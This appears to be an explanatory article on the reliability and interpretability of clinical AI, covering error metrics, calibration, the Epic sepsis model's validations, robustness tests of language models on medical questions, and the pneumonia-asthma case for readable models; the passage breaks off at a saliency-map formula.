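# Reliability and interpretability of AI in healthcare and medical decision support

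## How AI is used in medical decisions and how its errors are counted

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations about a particular patient's care. Older forms apply fixed rules. For example, a pharmacy system raises an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Artificial intelligence (AI) replaces these hand-written rules with patterns that a computer finds in data, such as past patients' records, labelled scans or large bodies of text. Hospitals use AI to predict which patients will deteriorate, read images, summarise records and suggest treatments. Patients also ask chatbots their own questions.

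Reliability and interpretability largely determine whether anyone should depend on these systems. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, over a stated period and under stated conditions. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand why a system gave an output and what that output means for the case. Both are hard to understand without knowing what kind of output a system produces and what counts as an error in it.

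### Three kinds of system

A risk model turns facts about a patient into a probability. In its simplest common form, logistic regression, developers start from the records of patients whose outcomes they know, and a fitting procedure picks a weight for each input so that the resulting probabilities match those outcomes as closely as possible. For a new patient, the software multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products to get a sum z, and squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1:

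p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A simple model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might use the formula z = −5 + 0.8 × lactate + 0.03 × (heart rate − 80), with weights invented for this example. A patient with a blood lactate of 4 and a heart rate of 120 gets z = −0.6, a risk of about 35%. A patient with a lactate of 1 and a heart rate of 80 gets z = −4.2, a risk of about 1.5%. The hospital chooses a risk threshold above which an alarm goes off. Many current risk models have far more inputs and replace the weighted sum with hundreds of decision trees or a neural network, but they still output one number.

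A digital chest X-ray is a grid of brightness values, which a typical image classifier passes through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers slide small filters across the image and compute how closely each patch matches a simple pattern, such as an edge. Later layers combine those matches into larger shapes, and the last layer produces a score for each label, such as 0.87 for "collapsed lung". The computer learns the filters during training by comparing its scores with labels that radiologists gave to thousands of images and adjusting the filters to reduce the difference. Although the score looks like a probability, images that score 0.87 may not show a collapsed lung 87% of the time.

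A large language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can yield different answers. This process does not check the text against a drug reference or the patient's chart. Many clinical products therefore search journals or guidelines first and add the retrieved passages to the model's input. This helps, but the answer can still depart from those passages or include a hallucination, which is plausible content that is false or has no support in its source.

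### Use in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale in the United States, keeps a public list of the AI devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. Radiology accounts for 1,230 of them and cardiovascular medicine for 154, so most of the list is software that works on images. *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of the FDA's device centre, records an update to the list on September 4. The true total is probably a little higher, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* leaves out a newly authorised device until the agency has published a summary of its decision. The count also doesn't show how many hospitals use these devices or whether patients benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical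 devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission for 0.2% of the devices then on the market.

No device on the list uses generative AI, which includes language models. A spokesperson for the US health department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had yet to authorise any generative AI device. The agency has given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit sale, to a few such tools from the company Aidoc and a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. These tools interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report.

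The language models that clinicians already use reached them by other routes. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that US law excludes some decision support from the definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, a professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. General-purpose chatbots are also outside the FDA's remit.

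The best-documented example is OpenEvidence, a platform where US clinicians type a question and get an answer with references to the medical literature. In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published a study of its use in JAMA, covering 952,008 clinicians and about 271 million questions since January 2024. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 by June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, and 51.9% of the questions were about clinical decisions. The Nonalgorithmic blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that questions outside the clinician's own specialty ranged from 35% of the total in one specialty to 88% in emergency medicine. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not check whether the answers were right.

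That omission matters more because a third of physicians' questions (33.1%) concerned treatment, against 13.9% for diagnosis. Most published evaluations, however, test diagnosis or exam-style questions, so the reliability of these tools in choosing a drug or dose remains largely unknown, according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study. It is also unclear whether specialised products are better than general models. Spichak, in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes a contested study in which general models outscored OpenEvidence on benchmarks, and finds little independent evidence that either type improves patients' outcomes. Adoption is proceeding without that evidence. On December 4, 2026, Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that OpenEvidence was offering hospitals free integration with their electronic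 health records, the software in which clinicians already read charts and place orders.

Surveys cover more tools but rely on physicians' own reports. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% had worked at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The survey's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 28% used AI to document visits or billing and 17% to assist with diagnosis. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that by November, more than half of physicians in a survey by Doximity, an online professional network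 for doctors, said they used AI daily. Physicians in that survey also worried about accuracy.

### What makes the stakes high

In a hypothetical case, a 78-year-old woman comes to a clinic with a bladder infection. She takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her kidneys filter blood at about a quarter of the normal rate. The clinician asks a language model which antibiotic to prescribe and at what dose.

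Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a standard drug for bladder infections, is dangerous for her. It slows the breakdown of warfarin, which can build up until she bleeds, and in someone with weak kidneys it can also raise blood potassium enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. Nitrofurantoin, another standard drug, interacts much less with warfarin, but it has to collect in the urine to work. Failing kidneys deliver too little of it there and leave more of it in the body, where it does harm. So an answer that accounts for the warfarin but not her kidneys can still be wrong. A defensible choice might be cefalexin at a reduced dose with an early test of her clotting, provided she is not allergic to it and the bacteria are likely to respond.

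As in other high-stakes domains, the harm here can be severe and irreversible. A bleed into the brain may kill the patient or leave her disabled, and correcting the prescription afterwards will not undo it. The possible errors also differ greatly in how much harm they do. A needless referral to a pharmacist takes a few minutes of the clinic's time, while a recommendation for the wrong drug may kill the patient, yet both errors lower a single accuracy figure by the same amount.

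The clinician often cannot check the answer in time. Checking this one properly means looking up the interaction, the dose for her kidney function and local antibiotic resistance patterns, which is most of the work the question was meant to save. An infection specialist might spot the mistake immediately, but the OpenEvidence figures suggest that the person asking is often not one.

Where a system produces a probability, the difference in costs determines where the alarm threshold should sit. Let a missed case cost M and a false alarm cost F. For a patient whose probability of having the condition is p, staying silent costs p × M on average, and sounding the alarm costs (1 − p) × F. The alarm is worth sounding when

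p > F / (F + M)

If missing a case of sepsis is 19 times as bad as a needless work-up, the threshold for acting is a predicted risk of 1/20, or 5%. The more harm a missed case does, the lower the threshold should be, but a lower threshold produces more false alarms. This calculation works only if the predictions are calibrated, meaning that five in every 100 patients given a 5% risk have sepsis.

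### Counting errors

For a system that either raises an alarm or does not, every patient falls into one of four groups: true positives (alarm, condition present), false positives (alarm, condition absent), false negatives (no alarm, condition present) and true negatives (no alarm, condition absent). The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who set off the alarm: true positives / (true positives + false negatives).
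- Specificity is the share of patients without the condition who do not set it off: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct: true positives / (true positives + false positives).

Developers tend to report sensitivity and specificity, but a nurse who hears an alarm needs the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. The table applies the same alarm, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, to 10,000 patients in three settings.

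| Share of patients with the condition | Patients with it | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 999 | 1% |

The alarm has the same sensitivity and specificity in every row, and only the numbers of sick and healthy patients change. At 1% prevalence, 100 patients are sick and 9,900 are healthy. The alarm sounds for nine tenths of the sick patients (90) and a tenth of the healthy ones (990), so staff answer twelve alarms for each sick patient they find. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only from 8% to 9%, while raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 48%. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the system classifies correctly, is misleading here because a system that never sounded an alarm would score 99%, compared with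 90% for this one.

Sensitivity and specificity both change when a hospital moves the threshold. Researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to compare models without choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with the condition score 0.8 and 0.3, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The patient with the condition scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

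The AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it does not measure some things that matter in patient care. If every probability a model produces were halved, its AUROC would stay the same, even though every patient's stated risk would now be wrong by a factor of two. The AUROC also does not depend on how common the condition is, so a model with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition is rare.

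This scheme is hard to apply to language models. An answer to the antibiotic question might contain a dozen separate claims about drugs, doses and interactions, and evaluators must decide whether to count errors by claim or by answer. If each of twelve claims has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 22% of answers contain at least one error. A developer could honestly publish either the 2% or the 22% figure. An answer can also be bad without containing a false claim. For example, every sentence about cefalexin may be true while the answer leaves out the dose reduction that her kidneys require. The wording and even the recommendation can vary between runs, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good. In a discussion paper of August 2026, the FDA acknowledged that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test, MedTech Dive reported.

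Screening such answers automatically also produces many false flags when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose that expert reviewers would judge 5% of a model's prescribing answers unsafe, and that a screening program has the same 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity as the alarm in the table. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are unsafe. The program flags 45 of those and 95 safe ones, so about two in three flags are false, and five unsafe answers reach the clinician unflagged.

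## What reliability means for a clinical AI system

Error counts describe how a system performed on one set of patients. Calling the system reliable is a broader claim because it also covers patients the system has not yet assessed.

The definition of reliability given earlier comes from engineering. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes it from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Testing a claim of reliability requires first specifying the requirement, the period and the conditions. For example, a hospital might require a sepsis alarm to catch 60% of cases before onset, with at most eight alerts per case, among adults on its general wards, for one year. Applying the claim to another hospital or year requires new evidence.

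Most reliability problems in clinical AI come from the conditions in which a system is used. An infusion pump fails when a part wears out, but a risk model with fixed weights gives the same score for the same inputs year after year. It fails when it receives inputs its developers did not prepare for, or when the patient population changes. Length of use also matters, because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions, as it does with the number of claims in a single answer. If each answer has an independent 1% risk of being unsafe, a clinician who asks 100 questions has only a 37% chance of never getting an unsafe answer.

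Researchers usually test reliability piece by piece, through properties that can come apart.

| Property | Meaning | A typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Outputs match the truth or the best available reference | Compare outputs with confirmed diagnoses |
| Calibration | Stated confidence matches how often the system is right | Check whether 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right |
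| Consistency | Repeated runs on one input give the same answer | Ask one question 20 times |
| Robustness | Performance holds when inputs change in ways that should not matter | Add typos or reword the question |
| Stability | Performance holds across hospitals, patient groups and time | Repeat the other tests at each site, in each group and each year |

NIST treats robustness and generalizability as one property, the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". Separating them is useful because we know the answer should stay the same in a robustness test, whereas the right answers may be different when testing generalizability at a new hospital.

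### Measuring calibration

Two formulas dominate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Zero is perfect, and a system that says 50% every time scores 0.25. Expected calibration error (ECE) starts by sorting the N predictions into bins of similar confidence. In each bin b, which holds n_b predictions, it compares the average confidence with the share that turned out right, and then it averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

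ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a language model answers 200 questions. It states 90% confidence in 100 of its answers, and 70 of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other 100, and 60 of those are right.

ECE = 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10

The system's stated confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average. The danger is that all of the excess confidence is in the answers a busy clinician is least likely to check. A stated confidence of 90% implies that ten of these 100 answers are wrong, but thirty are.

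The Brier score for the same 200 answers is 0.245. In the 90% bin, each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.81, for an average of 0.25, while the 60% bin averages 0.24. Correcting the 90% label to 70% would reduce the ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.225, because relabelling cannot change how poorly the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones.

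Few researchers measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum et al., 2026) cites a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, of which 1.2% measured calibration. In the paper's own tests of 16 openly available models, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy, and many models were overconfident.

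### Hard cases for the definitions

Each of these properties can look perfect in a system that nobody should use.

If a model recommends nitrofurantoin in 20 runs out of 20 for the woman on warfarin whose kidneys are failing, it is perfectly consistent and wrong every time. When two runs give incompatible doses, at least one must be wrong, but agreement proves much less, even between different models. *From Small to Large* (2026) lists 107 medical exam questions that all twelve models in a comparison were marked wrong on. In the three examples it reproduces, the models all chose the same answer, which differed from the official key. The models may share a mistake, but the key may also be at fault. One question depends on a figure that the dataset lacks, and in another a typographical error has garbled the "correct" option. No clinician has reviewed the 107 questions, so it isn't known how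 many are the models' errors.

Averages can hide poor reliability in a subgroup. For example, a model could be right for 98% of the 900 patients in a majority group and 68% of the 100 patients in a minority group, giving an overall accuracy of 95%. If it also states 95% confidence for everyone, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, because the two groups share a bin and their errors cancel. Yet its stated confidence is 27 percentage points too high for the minority group. Evaluators would see this only by calculating the results separately for each group.

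A well-calibrated system can still fail to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. In a hospital where 3% of patients develop sepsis, a model that gives every patient a 3% risk has an expected calibration error of zero. Its Brier score, 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.029, also looks excellent, because sepsis is rare and the squared gap between prediction and outcome is tiny for most patients. But its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and no risk threshold would separate the patients who develop sepsis from the rest. Having the system abstain when its confidence is too low would not help, because it would abstain for everyone or for no one. Evaluations therefore need to report a measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC, alongside calibration.

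### Distribution shift and the Epic Sepsis Model

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data a system was built on and those it is used on. A new hospital may treat sicker people, order tests at different times, or record them differently, and any or all of these differences can make a model's weights wrong. The best-known case in medicine is the sepsis model of Epic Systems, the largest US vendor of hospital record software. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression like the one described earlier but with many more inputs. Hundreds of hospitals began using it.

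*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospital. They had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The model, which recalculated its score every 15 minutes, had an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Of these, 843 (about 12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics, so it could have given staff useful information in 7% of the sepsis cases.

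Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic's analysis used billing codes to define it. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but called that definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The model also scored low outside Michigan. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 across external validations.

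Even the better figures may overstate how useful the model is, because its first version used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects sepsis already, so the order raises the score and the prediction counts as correct without telling the doctor anything new. Researchers quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suspected that the model was picking up clinicians' suspicions in this way.

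Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees instead of the first version's regression, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems after each had retrained it. To compare the sites, they used the score threshold at each one that detected 60% of sepsis cases.

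| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site. The old model, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. But one hospital's validation does not carry over to the next, even after local retraining, as the score column shows. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Across the sites, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

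Sensitivity also depends on which patients are counted. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. At Michigan, this exclusion removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so a sensitivity of 60% among the rest amounts to about 42% of all cases there. The exclusion is defensible, since no alarm can warn early about a patient who arrives with sepsis, but a hospital that expects the alarm to catch 60% of all its septic patients would be overestimating it.

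In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used to train the model, 0.94 under the one used for US hospital quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance.

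There were also large differences between groups that the overall number doesn't show. Two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and most of those patients were easy to tell apart from septic ones. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, where the decision is harder, the AUROC under the training definition was 0.75. Differences by sex and race were small. Wong, Currey and colleagues likewise found no group by age, sex, race or ethnicity that fared worse than its rate of sepsis would explain.

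Dutta and colleagues are among the few to report a calibration error, which was 0.05 under the training definition. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so by the formula above, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower error, 0.029. The researchers note that a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital should not use these scores as probabilities in a cost calculation.

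The evidence is mixed on whether the new model still depends on clinicians' suspicions. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong, Currey and colleagues made a similar correction and found only a slight drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift over time, but they followed the model for less than six months.

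Reviews that pool studies of different software versions can mislead readers about the current one. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis that put the average AUROC of Epic's sepsis model at 0.65. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies tested first-generation models, which is a fair objection to applying the figure to the second version. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second, so the figure remains a concern for many hospitals.

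Some models still perform well under shift. Duke University's health system built Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 for the model in four emergency departments of another health system. A hospital cannot tell in advance whether the model it has bought will perform this well on its own patients, which is the practical reason for testing locally. None of these AUROCs shows whether patients did better, which is a question for clinical trials.

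### Disturbing the input of language models

Unlike a sepsis model, which takes the same list of inputs for every patient, a language model accepts whatever text someone types. Researchers therefore test its robustness by altering the text and checking whether the answer changes.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing questions, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. A model that works out the answer from the case should choose "none" because the expected option is missing, but one that has learned which options tend to go with which symptoms may choose a familiar wrong one.

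| Model | Right on original (of 68) | Right on modified (of 68) | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 34 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38 |

The two models with the smallest drops, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, are the ones trained to reason at length before answering. Bedi and colleagues take the drops as evidence of pattern matching. That is plausible, but the drops could also reflect harder questions, because choosing "none" requires a test-taker to reject every other option outright instead of picking the best of several. The study had no group of doctors answering the same questions for comparison. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o's score of 85% on the original questions poorly predicted its performance when the expected answer was absent.

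Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested changes to patients' messages that should matter even less. They took questions from cancer patients and posts from an online health forum and made nine altered versions of each. Some had typos, extra white space or text all in capitals, some swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others used anxious or colourful language. Four models, including GPT-4, then judged whether the patient should manage at home, should see a clinician, or needed a resource such as a lab test. Because a language model's answers vary by chance, the researchers also reran the unaltered messages and counted only the changes beyond that variation.

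Advice about managing at home changed 7 percentage points more often than chance variation would explain, and 13 points more often with colourful language. Where clinicians had supplied a reference answer, the share of cases in which an alteration wrongly shifted the advice towards home care rose by about 4 points. Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In a separate test with simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points. With extra white space inserted, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

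Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a small language model both wrote the tonal changes and sorted the answers into categories, although the researchers checked samples of its work. A dramatic description might also reasonably change a doctor's view of how ill someone is. Extra white space gives no medical reason to change the advice, yet it shifted the home-care advice by 6 points. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, that follow-up work found language models fragile to changes that human clinicians were robust to.

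All of those models are now old, and newer ones do better on some of these tests. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, answered 94.6% of ordinary medical questions correctly and chose "None of the above" in 73.9% of the questions where that was correct. The gap of about 21 points is smaller than GPT-4o's 37, but the comparison is loose because Bedi and colleagues used the same questions in both conditions and *Jev in Medicine* did not.

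Questions with no possible answer remain a serious weakness. GPT-6 Sol chose "I don't know or cannot answer" in only 8.6% of the cases where it was the right response. Jev, the evaluation's main subject, did so in 10.5%. Jev also picked a substantive answer to 52 of 100 questions about an organ that does not exist. The instructions had not warned either model that some questions might be unanswerable. In earlier work, adding such a warning to the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 3.7% to around 50%. But a clinician who does not realize that a question has a false premise will not add the warning.

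The effect on accuracy also depends on the kind of disturbance. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) compares two kinds in small models. Adding false content to the question lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points, while putting medical terms into lay language lowered it by 0 to 2. Rewording is hard to test because software that measures how similar two sentences are may treat "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as near-equivalents. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore kept a rewording only if each version logically implied the other, and had a clinical expert audit the results. They found that extra medical training did not consistently make models steadier. Changes in a model's confidence were also only weakly related to changes in its answers, so a doctor could not tell from a displayed confidence figure which answers depend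 on the phrasing.

A leading model of 2026 handles questions with the expected option missing better than earlier models did, but it still rarely identifies unanswerable questions. The evidence on the effects of wording is thinner for the strongest systems, because both 2026 rewording studies used small or openly available models. It is unclear whether stray white space would still change the advice of a model like GPT-6 Sol.

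### What studies of "reliability" measure in practice

Most clinical questions have no answer key, unlike exam questions, so researchers often ask people to judge a model's answers. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care Settings* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 such studies, published up to July 2025, to see what reliability meant in them. It grouped their criteria into six categories: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency.

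In studies of this kind, calling a chatbot reliable usually means that a few clinicians read its answers and rated them accurate. Accuracy was a criterion in 56 of the 71 studies, safety in 18 and consistency in 13. Some of those 13 looked for contradictions within a single answer instead of repeating the question. The six criteria include clarity and relevance, although a clear and relevant answer can recommend the wrong drug. They leave out calibration and stability across sites or over time.

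The ratings are also hard to compare across studies. Panels generally had five members or fewer, most often clinicians from a single specialty, and many scored answers on a five-point scale or a rubric the researchers had devised. Five studies did not define their criteria. Two studies can therefore both report "reliability" of 4.2 out of 5 but have measured different things. Yang and colleagues found that subjective judgement was one of the main limitations researchers reported, so the same model might also score differently with another panel.

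Standards bodies may provide common methods for assessing reliability. A working draft from ISO and IEC, *Artificial Intelligence — Reliability assessment of AI systems*, describes metrics and a statistical procedure for assessing any AI system. Because the draft is general, hospitals and developers would still have to decide which failures count in a prescribing tool and how many they can accept.

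## What interpretability means and whether medicine needs it

A hospital can test a system's reliability without knowing how the system works, by comparing its outputs with what happened to patients. Interpretability concerns why the system gave an output. People use the term to mean at least four different things, and a product may offer only one of them.

### Four things called interpretability

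*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain something or present it to a person in understandable terms. This definition doesn't specify what the person should understand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers gave different and sometimes non-overlapping reasons for wanting interpretability, and many accounts of what makes a model interpretable.

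Some models are simple enough to understand by reading them. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) summarises Lipton's terms for this. A model is simulatable if a person can follow the whole of it, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The two-input sepsis formula given earlier meets both conditions. A formula with 4,000 inputs might be decomposable, but nobody could work through it at the bedside. Lipton therefore questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

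Developers often add post hoc explanations to models that nobody can read. Each explanation accounts for one output and is produced after it. It may be a heat map on an X-ray, a list of factors that raised a risk score or a paragraph of reasoning. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. It is plausible if it matches what a clinician would expect to hear, but a plausible explanation can be false.

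Lipton calls readability "transparency", but regulators and hospitals more often use that word to mean disclosing how developers built and tested a system and where it falls short. A vendor can disclose all of this about a neural network even if nobody, including the vendor, can explain why the network flagged a particular patient.

Finally, a system can supply evidence that lets the user check an answer, such as a link to a guideline or to a test result in the patient's chart. The clinician can then judge the answer without knowing how the system arrived at it. For the woman on warfarin with failing kidneys, the four look like this:

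| What the clinician gets | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A readable model | A dosing rule with her kidney function as an input | Whether the rule is right |
| A post hoc explanation | A paragraph that gives her kidneys as the reason for avoiding nitrofurantoin | Whether that was the actual reason |
| Transparency | A document on the system's training data and test results | Why it gave this answer for her |
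| Checkable evidence | Links to the drug's label and her latest kidney test | Whether the next answer will be right |

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The standard example of what a readable model can do comes from a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that neural networks ranked the patients best, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team also tried a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. One strange rule predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma.

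Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died less often than average. If the rule-based system had learned this pattern, the neural networks almost certainly had too.

Testing accuracy on the same data would not have exposed the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthmatic patients die when they get intensive care and 25% would die at home. A network trained on the records predicts a 5% risk for them. The asthmatic patients held back from the same records for testing also got intensive care, and 5% of them died, so the prediction looks perfectly calibrated. A network that predicted 25% would score worse. But if a hospital sends asthmatic patients home because of the 5% figure, up to a quarter of them die.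 A larger test set from the same hospitals would not help, because it would contain hardly any asthmatic patients who had been treated at home.

People caught the error because they could read the rule. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls that the team showed the rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real and worked out its cause.

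The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from a neural network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. But they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also get aggressive treatment and survive more often, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could see the negative weight and change it.

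Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j is a curve that shows how much one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each f_jk does the same for a pair of inputs. Their sum has the same role as z in logistic regression, so a doctor can inspect the model one graph at a time and delete or redraw any graph that makes no sense. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project had not recognised. The heart-rate graph revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

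Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. Its AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines too many decision trees for anyone to read.

The approach had limits. A second model in the same study, which predicted readmission to hospital, had more than 4,000 terms, and the researchers illustrated it with three patients instead of examining every term. The graphs also show associations, so deleting the asthma term could leave part of the error in related terms such as wheezing. A reader also has to know enough to recognise a mistake. Anyone with medical training would question the asthma rule, but the pneumonia model also showed a jump in risk at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues could not say whether the jump occurred because doctors treated patients over 85 differently or was an artefact.

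### How heat maps and attributions work

An image classifier has no such curves to inspect, so developers usually explain its outputs with a saliency map, or heat map, which colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The simplest kind uses the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

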